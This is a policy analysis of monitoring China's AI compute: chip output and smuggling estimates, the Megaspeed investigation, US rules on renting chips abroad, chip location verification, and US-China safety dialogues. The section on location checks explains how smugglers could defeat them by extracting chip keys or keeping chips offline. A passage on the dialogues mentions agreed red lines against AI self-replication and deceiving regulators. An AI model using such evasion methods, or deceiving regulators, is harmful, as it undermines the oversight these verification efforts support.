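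Inefficient chips make a large training run easier to find because the run draws more power. At Horinger's ratio of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the 290,000 H100-equivalents needed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would draw about 610 MW before cooling. The figure assumed earlier was 400 MW, including cooling.

### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It calculated this by adding up the memory that Huawei could obtain.

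| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence ranges, Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026) ("Huawei fights back, aiming to double AI chip shipments") reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources also gave a figure of 1.5 million chips.

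Memory is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production in Epoch AI's model. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario where Chinese HBM capacity in 2030 is 18 times its level at the end of 2026, output would be 12 to 18 million.

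Lithography is the other limit. Without EUV machines, SMIC prints its finest circuits by exposing each layer several times on older equipment, which lowers output and increases defects. Its best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. Outside estimates of SMIC's capacity also differ. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* called 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 a conservative estimate, while the Wall Street Journal's figure for Chinese chipmakers that year was about 30,000.

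Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint from 2026 to 2028. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, expected SMIC's capacity to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips. This disagreement matters for monitoring because the scarcest input is the best one to count, and inspectors who tracked memory would learn little if the real limit were wafers.

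*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers now account for more than half of the country's AI chip market. ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* ("Huawei matches Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market") cites an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Huawei and Nvidia each took about 40 percent of spending in 2025. Those shares describe recent sales, but ChinaTalk's figures suggest that Chinese designs also make up about half of the compute installed in China, 904,000 of 1.8 million H100-equivalents. However, chips counted as domestic can contain parts made elsewhere. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

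### Whether Chinese laboratories train on them

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says the company is training its next Qwen model on in-house chips. He is in a position to know, but he also has a chip business to promote, and he did not say how many chips Alibaba is using or whether Nvidia chips did part of the work. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's chip unit had sold about 470,000 chips, equivalent to 70,500 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, these chips together could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Wu's claim is therefore plausible for a large model, but not for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

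The evidence on DeepSeek is weaker and partly contradictory. Gulf News qualified its statement about DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips with "reportedly". In an earlier attempt, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek did adapt its V4 model, released in April 2026, to Huawei's hardware, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes that work as support for inference, which is much easier than training.

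Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. Liang said in a meeting with investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind, whereas Epoch AI puts the gap at three to four years.

The evidence makes it likely that some large-scale training has been done on Chinese chips, but none of that evidence comes from an outsider who saw the training. Epoch AI reports that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. If so, the largest Chinese runs probably still depend on hardware that appears in an American company's sales records, though those records don't show where smuggled chips end up.

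### An error larger than a training run

Suppose the best outside estimate of China's stock is 2 million reference chips, with an error of 30 percent either way. If China declared 2 million, a foreign government could not rule out another 600,000 undeclared chips, about twice the 290,000 needed for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. To rule out one hidden run of that size, the error would have to be below 14.5 percent, or below about 7 percent if the stock doubled.

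ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents has a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models need, gave almost the same total, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only within a factor of ten.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' accounts |
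| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and rated speeds |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Criminal cases, press reports and simulation |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Tenders, press reports and simulation |

A monitor looking for hidden compute cares most about how far the true amount could exceed the estimate. The upper limit for Chinese-designed chips is 22 percent above the central estimate, about the same as for legal imports, while the upper limit for smuggled chips is almost three times the central estimate. If domestic production replaced smuggling, the uncertainty would narrow. Several Chinese chip designers also plan to sell shares to the public, and their prospectuses should reveal more about shipments.

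Inspections would reduce the error further. Suppose inspectors count 1.4 million chips at declared sites with a 1 percent error, or 14,000 chips. If the 30 percent error applies only to the other 600,000 chips, it amounts to 180,000, for a combined error of 194,000. That is too small to hide a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, but large enough to hide one of 6 × 10²⁶.

China could also declare its production, and inspectors could check the figures against wafers and memory. They would need to see the rejects as well. If a factory starts enough wafers for a million chips and reports that half failed when only 40 percent did, it can divert 100,000 good chips. Counting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would catch some of this, but half of Huawei's expected output in 2026 uses a different kind, similar to the memory in phones.

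Declarations of compute also need agreed units. According to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article, a Chinese official said in a speech that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 1 petaflop on 16-bit numbers and 2 on 8-bit numbers, so the figure could mean about 1.6 million H100s or 800,000, depending on the precision used.

The trade conflict gives Beijing a strong reason to refuse such declarations. A record of wafers and failure rates would show American officials where SMIC struggles, and they could use it to choose the next tool to restrict.

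### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. A single case can change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news that executives of the server maker Supermicro had been accused of planning to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

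The Singapore company Megaspeed shows how hard it is to confirm suspected chip diversion even when the supplier keeps records. Megaspeed was spun off from a Chinese gaming and cloud company in 2023 and soon bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's best chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. In 2024 American officials visited a data centre run by its Malaysian subsidiary and found some chips still in their boxes. They suspected that Megaspeed might send chips on to China but had no conclusive proof, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？* ("Did banned Nvidia AI chips flow to China?"), which relays a New York Times report.

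In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents then made an on-site check with Singaporean officers and interviewed the chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The New York Times reported that large shipments still reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

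Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer, and an internal review at Nvidia found no evidence of one. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer. Renting computing power to Alibaba from Malaysia could explain many of the purchases without any smuggling, and an inspector looking at a rack there cannot tell who is using it. In November 2026 the US government confirmed that its criminal investigation was continuing.

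US agencies first noticed Megaspeed in 2024 through their own monitoring, and they could later ask Nvidia what it had sold to the company. Two years after the investigation began, they had still not said publicly where all the chips went. If the supplier were Chinese, American investigators would probably not even get the sales records.

### Rented computing and the November rule

Renting grew out of a gap in the controls. A rule of October 2023 barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether that covered a Malaysian data centre renting out time on its chips. Chinese companies therefore appeared free to rent the advanced chips they could not buy. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences to buy chips, as Quartz (2026) reported, and in November it turned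 its attention to renting.

The rule of 16 November took effect three days later. Suppliers of advanced American chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another restricted country. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres that share work count as one, so a customer cannot lawfully avoid the limit by spreading a job among them.

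The threshold is low enough to matter for a safety agreement. In 100 days, 750 such chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A customer who stayed below the threshold at every site would need nearly 390 unconnected data centres to assemble 290,000 chips.

The rule also requires exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not supply this information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The rule covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States, in which case the recipient must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New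 Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia also plans to make its data centres disclose chip imports and power use.

The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and it supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its authority to such services (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to a technology vendor's blog (Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026)), but it had not become law by mid-November. BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covered rentals (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). A data centre challenging the rule in court could argue that BIS would not have supported the bill if it already had this power.

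China's commerce ministry says the new US rule on remote access to AI chips breaks agreements between Trump and Xi, threatens the global chip supply, and interferes with normal business between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*.

The rule may fail as a source of information because the customers it turns away will look elsewhere. ChinaTalk had called for customer checks of this kind because rented computing was the least certain part of its estimate, but the checks serve a policy of refusing Chinese customers. One Chinese analyst told Global Times (2026) that a long halt in sales of Nvidia's older H200 could speed up the move to domestic chips, and the limits on renting add to the same pressure. If a Chinese company moves a training run from Malaysia to Inner Mongolia, Washington will not learn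 about it from customer checks in Malaysia.

### The case for two separate industries

Self-sufficiency could also make an agreement easier to reach. If China declared all its chips today, the list would include some that entered the country in breach of American law, which make up perhaps a third of its compute by Epoch AI's median estimate. BIS could use the serial numbers to trace the sellers and sanction the buyers. A declaration of only Chinese chips would not give BIS that evidence.

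If China made its own chips, it would also have less reason to fear being cut off. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep the country dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials found the remark insulting, and regulators privately asked companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. If China no longer needed those chips, its negotiators could judge a safety proposal without worrying that Washington would later use chip supply to change the terms. But Washington would lose its simplest way to penalize China for breaking an agreement.

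Arms control offers some support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union each built their own missiles and could trust their own hardware. The INF Treaty applied the same rules to both, and its inspectors could monitor factory gates without the two countries sharing a supplier. Chips are harder to inspect because there are millions of them and a legal chip looks the same as a secret one. A government's trust in its own chips also would not help its rival, whose inspectors need to trust the data from those chips.

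Equal rules would also be hard to write. China could open factories on its own territory to inspectors, but TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Reciprocal inspection would put Chinese inspectors in Taiwanese factories, which Taipei would probably refuse. The same production limit would also affect the two countries very differently. A cap of 1 million H100-equivalents a year would cut Nvidia's output by more than 95 percent and leave Huawei's unchanged.

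Full self-sufficiency is a long way off. Analysts quoted by the Wall Street Journal think China needs at least ten years to match today's EUV machines. Until then, its chipmakers depend on foreign equipment, and outsiders can use the sellers' delivery records to estimate a rough upper limit on Chinese output. Tighter controls on that equipment would slow China's production, but they would also encourage Chinese chipmakers to replace the last suppliers whose records a foreign government can read.

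## Location tracking in chips: export enforcement or shared verification

Nvidia's sales records show where the company sent a chip, but not where the chip is now. Location verification could confirm the place or country where a chip is operating. The US Congress is close to requiring this check, or a substitute for it, on exported AI chips. An agreement to limit large training runs could use the same check to confirm that chips stay at declared sites. But Chinese regulators already treat tracking features in American chips as a threat.

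### How a chip shows where it is

A modern AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key, and its maker can recognise signatures made with that key. To check the chip's location, an inspector uses a landmark server, a computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so a smuggler cannot replay an old answer.

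A server at a known location can be used to work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing the chip's reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of reply time allows for at most 100 km of distance. Suppose a chip is licensed for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets its reply in 3 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 km of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The 3-millisecond reply therefore rules out China, though it doesn't give the chip's exact location.

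Most errors make a chip look farther away than it is, because cables take detours, networks get busy and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If the Johor chip took 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including Shenzhen, so the inspector couldn't tell whether it had left Johor. Inspectors can safely subtract only the shortest time that signing could take. If they subtract more, a distant chip can pass as a near one.

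Someone could also extract the key from a chip in Shenzhen and load it onto a computer in Johor, which would reply in the chip's place. Location is harder to verify near borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if it received a reply within 1.4 milliseconds. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that satellite links could give more accurate results near borders.

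A smuggler is more likely to keep a chip offline than to fake its location. Chips also cannot respond to location checks while they are in transit or storage, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out, so a missing response is ambiguous. If 1 percent of 100,000 monitored chips stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, investigators would have 1,000 cases a month to look into, and a few dozen thefts could easily go unnoticed among them. A chip that does respond may still be rented to a Chinese customer.

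*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed verifying chip locations as an unsolved research question. By September 2025, engineers had demonstrated the landmark method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025), a bill to require location verification for exported AI chips. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the requirement. It would also direct the department to study ways of checking what a chip is computing and of changing how a smuggled chip works.

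A 15 July draft of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) crossed out both of those studies. It added that the law did not direct the department to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a later version offered in June for the House defence bill, allows more flexibility in the method. Exporters would need a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. They could use landmark servers, regular counts at the customer's site, or confirmation from an American company that keeps control of the chips. The department would have a year to issue its final rule, and it could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip.

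Three other provisions matter for relations with China:

- The requirement covers any AI data-centre chip on the control list that leaves the United States, so it would probably apply to H200s sold legally to Chinese companies. The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and buyers.
- Chips inside the United States are exempt.
- The law does not "direct" the department to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid one either. It leaves the department's other powers intact and calls for yearly studies of stronger mechanisms.

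The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its chairman, Brian Mast, described the bill's purpose as "winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The bill is now part of the annual defence package, which Congress had not passed as of 4 December. According to Eastland, negotiators made minimal changes to the chip bills, and this one would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

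American critics worry about security too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could compromise the systems the chips power, including those of allied countries. This objection is stronger against new features inside the chip than against counting chips on site, which the June text also allows.

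### Nvidia's own software

Eastland reports that Nvidia had been part of an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install, and said its chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors (hidden ways for outsiders to get into a system).

The software, called Fleet Intelligence, was initially optional. Nvidia first required it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than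 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The customer installs a program that reports on each chip to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia can estimate a chip's location from these reports and from network delays. The program also sends Nvidia signed evidence of the chip's identity to check. In May 2026 Nvidia offered this identity check only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H20 and H200, the chips that Washington has let China buy, belong to an older generation. The demonstration on the H100, which is from the same generation, suggests that this is a limit of the product rather than of the hardware.

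Some customers accept tracking if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would install the software if it helped them get approval. Chinese companies might make the same choice, but their government would have to allow it.

### From reporting a location to limiting use

Proposals for chips that do more than report their location go back to *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote in 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed a security module on the chip that would check for a valid operating licence, which a regulator or the chip's maker would renew periodically. A chip without a valid licence would slow down or stop. They argued that this needed no secret monitoring or back door, and that chips and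 phones already on sale had many of the necessary security features.

For a chip's owner, a licence that can expire works like a kill switch. If Washington controlled renewals, it could shut down a Chinese data centre by letting the licences on its chips expire. The United States could then in effect take back chips it had sold in return for safety commitments, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of such deals. It would also give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy other chips.

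*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a chip that determines its own location and restricts itself in places under export controls. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) looked for a design that rival governments might share. They would put a separate processor beside the AI chip to check its work against agreed rules, and seal both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The design would be open source. It could enforce a limit on training as well as reveal violations, but it is still a proposal.

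### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company to explain the risk of back doors in the H20 and submit evidence. The CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either feature, and Nvidia denied that it did.

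The House draft that disclaimed kill switches was 16 days old by then, though Chinese officials may not have seen it. Huizenga's original bill, which included a study of changing how smuggled chips work, was public.

In August the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian called the H20 unsafe, and Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had advised companies against using it, especially for government work. The same month, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing AI chips. The devices were not built into the chips, but they made Chinese suspicion look more reasonable.

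Chinese officials also had other motives. They wanted companies to buy domestic chips, and Lutnick's remark about keeping China dependent had just insulted them. In January 2026 they cleared three of China's largest technology companies to buy the H200, according to Reuters sources cited by the Washington Examiner. They probably would not have done so if they were convinced that Nvidia built back doors into its chips, though they may have thought the risk tolerable in commercial data centres. Security was still an issue in May, when Fudan University described fears of tampering during the American tests.

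The dispute therefore leaves unclear how much tracking itself matters to Beijing, but it shows that a bill in Congress can damage trust in a chip even if the chip lacks the feature the bill proposes.

### One signal, two uses

If the US Commerce Department runs the server in Singapore, it can use a response from the Johor chip to help decide whether to license more chips for that data centre. Washington and Beijing could instead run the server together under an agreed limit on AI training, and both could use the same response to confirm that the chip is where its owner declared it to be.

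American export enforcement could help prepare a shared verification system. It gives companies a reason to pay for the engineering, which no safety agreement does yet. After a year or two of Nvidia's programme, engineers should know how often chips in permitted locations fail the check and how smugglers try to defeat it. Most of the tracking would also take place in countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese officials have less standing to object.

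Using location tracking to enforce export controls could also make a shared verification system harder to accept. A Chinese negotiator who has watched American officials use location data to cut off Chinese buyers would expect them to use shared data in the same way. A precise list of data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage or bomb them. And the more often Chinese companies lose chips because of tracking, the more reason they have to buy from Huawei, whose chips would not respond to an American server. Huizenga's June text allows for this shift by letting the Commerce Department waive the requirement if foreign competitors sell enough chips without it.

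Location tracking probably does the most harm when it is applied to chips sold legally to China. Washington could avoid much of that harm by limiting deliveries of those chips or having an agreed auditor count them, and using location software only for shipments to third countries. A real drawback is that Washington would be less able to notice when a licensed buyer passed chips to the Chinese military, but Chinese officials would have less evidence that every American chip is a monitoring device.

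Whether better design can repair trust depends on what Chinese officials fear. If they mainly fear remote shutdown, a feature that reports a chip's location but cannot disable it can address their concern. If they object to any foreign government knowing where their chips are, no design will satisfy them, and they would probably reject a chip registry and inspections too. The CAC complained about both tracking and shutdown in July 2025, so its statement doesn't show which concern is the main one.

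### What a jointly trusted version needs

Export enforcement requires knowing which country a chip is in, while verifying a training limit requires knowing which building. Chips at a declared data centre in Inner Mongolia would have to reply to a landmark server beside it in under 1 millisecond to show that they were not at a secret site 100 km away. The United States would need its own equipment in China to trust that server, and China would need the same in the United States, so location verification would become a form of on-site inspection.

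Both governments would also need access to the full design, including the software inside the chip and how the maker installs the keys. Access to the design would not prove that a factory followed it, so each government would need to take finished chips apart. If 1 percent of a shipment had been altered, testing 300 chips chosen at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling would probably miss a handful of altered chips sent to one sensitive customer.

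Both sides would more easily accept chips that cannot be shut down remotely, but the agreement would then depend on governments to punish violations. The same rules would have to cover both countries' chips, including Huawei's. The table compares these requirements with the American versions.

| Requirement | Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | Left to the Commerce Department | The customer's program is open source, but Nvidia checks the results |
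| Inspection by both governments | No role for China | No role for China |
| No remote shutdown | Not required, but not ruled out | The program can only read data |
| Both countries' chips | Exempts chips in the United States | Nvidia chips only |

Fleet Intelligence comes closer to meeting the technical requirements for shared verification than the political ones. Chinese engineers could read the program that collects the data, but they would still have to trust an American company about what the data prove. Nvidia could in principle hand the checking over to a joint body, but getting Huawei to build compatible keys into its chips would require a decision by the Chinese government.

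As of early December 2026, no company or government had publicly demonstrated a system that met all four requirements. The designs closest to meeting them put the monitoring equipment outside the chip, such as the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed for data-centre traffic, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Nobody has tested such equipment on American and Chinese chips together.

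Covering both countries' chips would also require Washington to accept checks on chips in American data centres. Nvidia chips in Virginia would have to respond to a server that Chinese officials trusted, and the companies that own them would have many of the same objections that Chinese companies have now. Huizenga's bill exempts chips in the United States even from American location checks.

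## Research exchange and shared testing between the two countries

Engineers from both countries would need to work together on any monitoring equipment that both governments could trust. American and Chinese AI specialists already meet regularly, but mostly outside government. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel.

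### Unofficial dialogues and what they produce

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by a recent graduate, describes the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's CISS as the most durable of these channels. The dialogue began in October 2019, and Tsinghua CISS counted 14 rounds by June 2026. Two foundations, the Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, fund it, so it did not need either government's money to continue. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to mutual interest rather than trust, because both governments see that AI could accidentally escalate a conflict.

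The dialogue's main product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Brookings and CISS published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. The glossary is useful because people can use the same term with different aims. Kimmel notes that when Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he could have meant protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users.

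If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that the dialogue helped lead to the 2024 Geneva talks, it has influenced officials at least once. But China Focus finds no mechanism for passing the glossary's definitions to NIST, the American standards institute. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), the host, Hass, says he has heard scepticism about Track II talks both during and since his time in government.

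The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists rather than foreign-policy specialists. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has convened five sessions since October 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the participants' 2023 call for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines, including self-replication and deceiving regulators. At a later session in Venice, they proposed joint work on ways to verify claims about AI systems. A session in Shanghai in July 2025 covered AI systems that deceive people.

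China Focus argues that these scientists have influence because they also advise their governments, but that influence is hard to trace. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (September 2026) reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk, which the scientists had warned about for years. But the regulator could have taken the idea from many other sources, including the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed in 2023. After the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) judged that Chinese authorities still cared mainly about politically sensitive content. It expected proposals about loss of control to get little support and thought joint work against criminals and terrorists was more promising.

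Some unofficial talks overlap with the trade negotiations. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of a Track II dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in the last week of October 2025, the week Trump and Xi met in Busan. Former officials and experts discussed semiconductors and other subjects, and produced the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The National Committee also hosted Bessent's speech on the AI dialogue a year later, so it has access to the official in charge, though this does not show that he used the agreement.

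Track 1.5 talks include serving officials. The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing on 25 August 2026, less than four weeks before Bessent and He Lifeng held the first official AI session. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), the participants included Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, as well as American groups such as the Asia Society. The agenda covered political trust, trade and cooperation on AI. MLex's summary, published the same day, gives no results. It also names no American official, so Washington may have had to rely on the American experts' reports of the talks, while Chinese officials could hear those experts directly.

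Scientists from both countries also write joint assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI alongside contributors from Carnegie, Oxford and other Western institutions. In September, Xiao Qian of CISS used the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic harm) to propose an agenda for the official talks, with misuse first. Her proposal shows that the report has reached policy advisers in Beijing, though an adviser's article is not a negotiating position.

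### Safety testing in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, has turned many of the scientists' concerns into tests. With Concordia AI, it wrote what The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* calls China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. A companion report used the framework to evaluate more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the evaluations built on international practice, which helps explain why Anthropic's Jack Clark found the results similar to his own company's.

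This work has an unusually direct route to officials. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs an official standards group whose vice-chairs include staff from China's computer emergency centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

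Mutual recognition would require the two countries' tests to measure the same thing, and they may not. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, had listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A test designed that way checks whether a chatbot produces forbidden text. The American documents call for measuring how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could find on the internet. A model could pass the first test by refusing to answer and still fail the second if a user found a way around the refusal. CAICT later moved hazardous chemicals to a category for red lines, so the two approaches may be converging.

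Good tests also do not oblige companies to act on the results. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of Chinese companies' safety commitments in 2025, and that none of the Chinese signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was also incomplete among signatories from other countries.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, began work in February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). China Focus points out that some of its members have direct government ties. These members can influence policy, but Western partners cannot be sure that they speak independently. American participants in Track II talks are independent, but they seldom work with the people who brief Congress on AI. Asia Society notes that no single American agency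 is responsible for evaluating advanced models and receiving the participants' findings.

### How decoupling narrows the contact

The available figures on joint research cannot show whether chip controls reduced it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and kept that position. But it leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so its figures stop about when BIS introduced its first broad chip controls. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

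Chinese AI safety research grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, according to figures from Concordia AI's database reported in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. At one event in China, researchers credited earlier work by American and British groups, including METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Much of the exchange happens through reading, which needs no visa or agreement, and it runs mostly one way. The podcast describes a Chinese technology company whose software agent reads American discussion of AI safety every day and files a report, while no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at a leading Chinese university.

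Joint projects are more exposed to politics. Bucknall and colleagues describe guidance that tells academics to check foreign partners and their institutions against sanctions lists, look for military links and consult the Commerce Control List. These checks depend on the partner and the general subject, and take little account of the particular technology. If a co-author works at a listed university, a paper on catching deceptive models could therefore raise the same difficulty as one on training models faster. Disputes over sanctioned institutions have also arisen at conferences.

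Visa limits affect meetings as well as research posts. The five International Dialogues on AI Safety took place in Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, none of them in the United States. Visa rules may be part of the reason, but the locations alone do not prove it.

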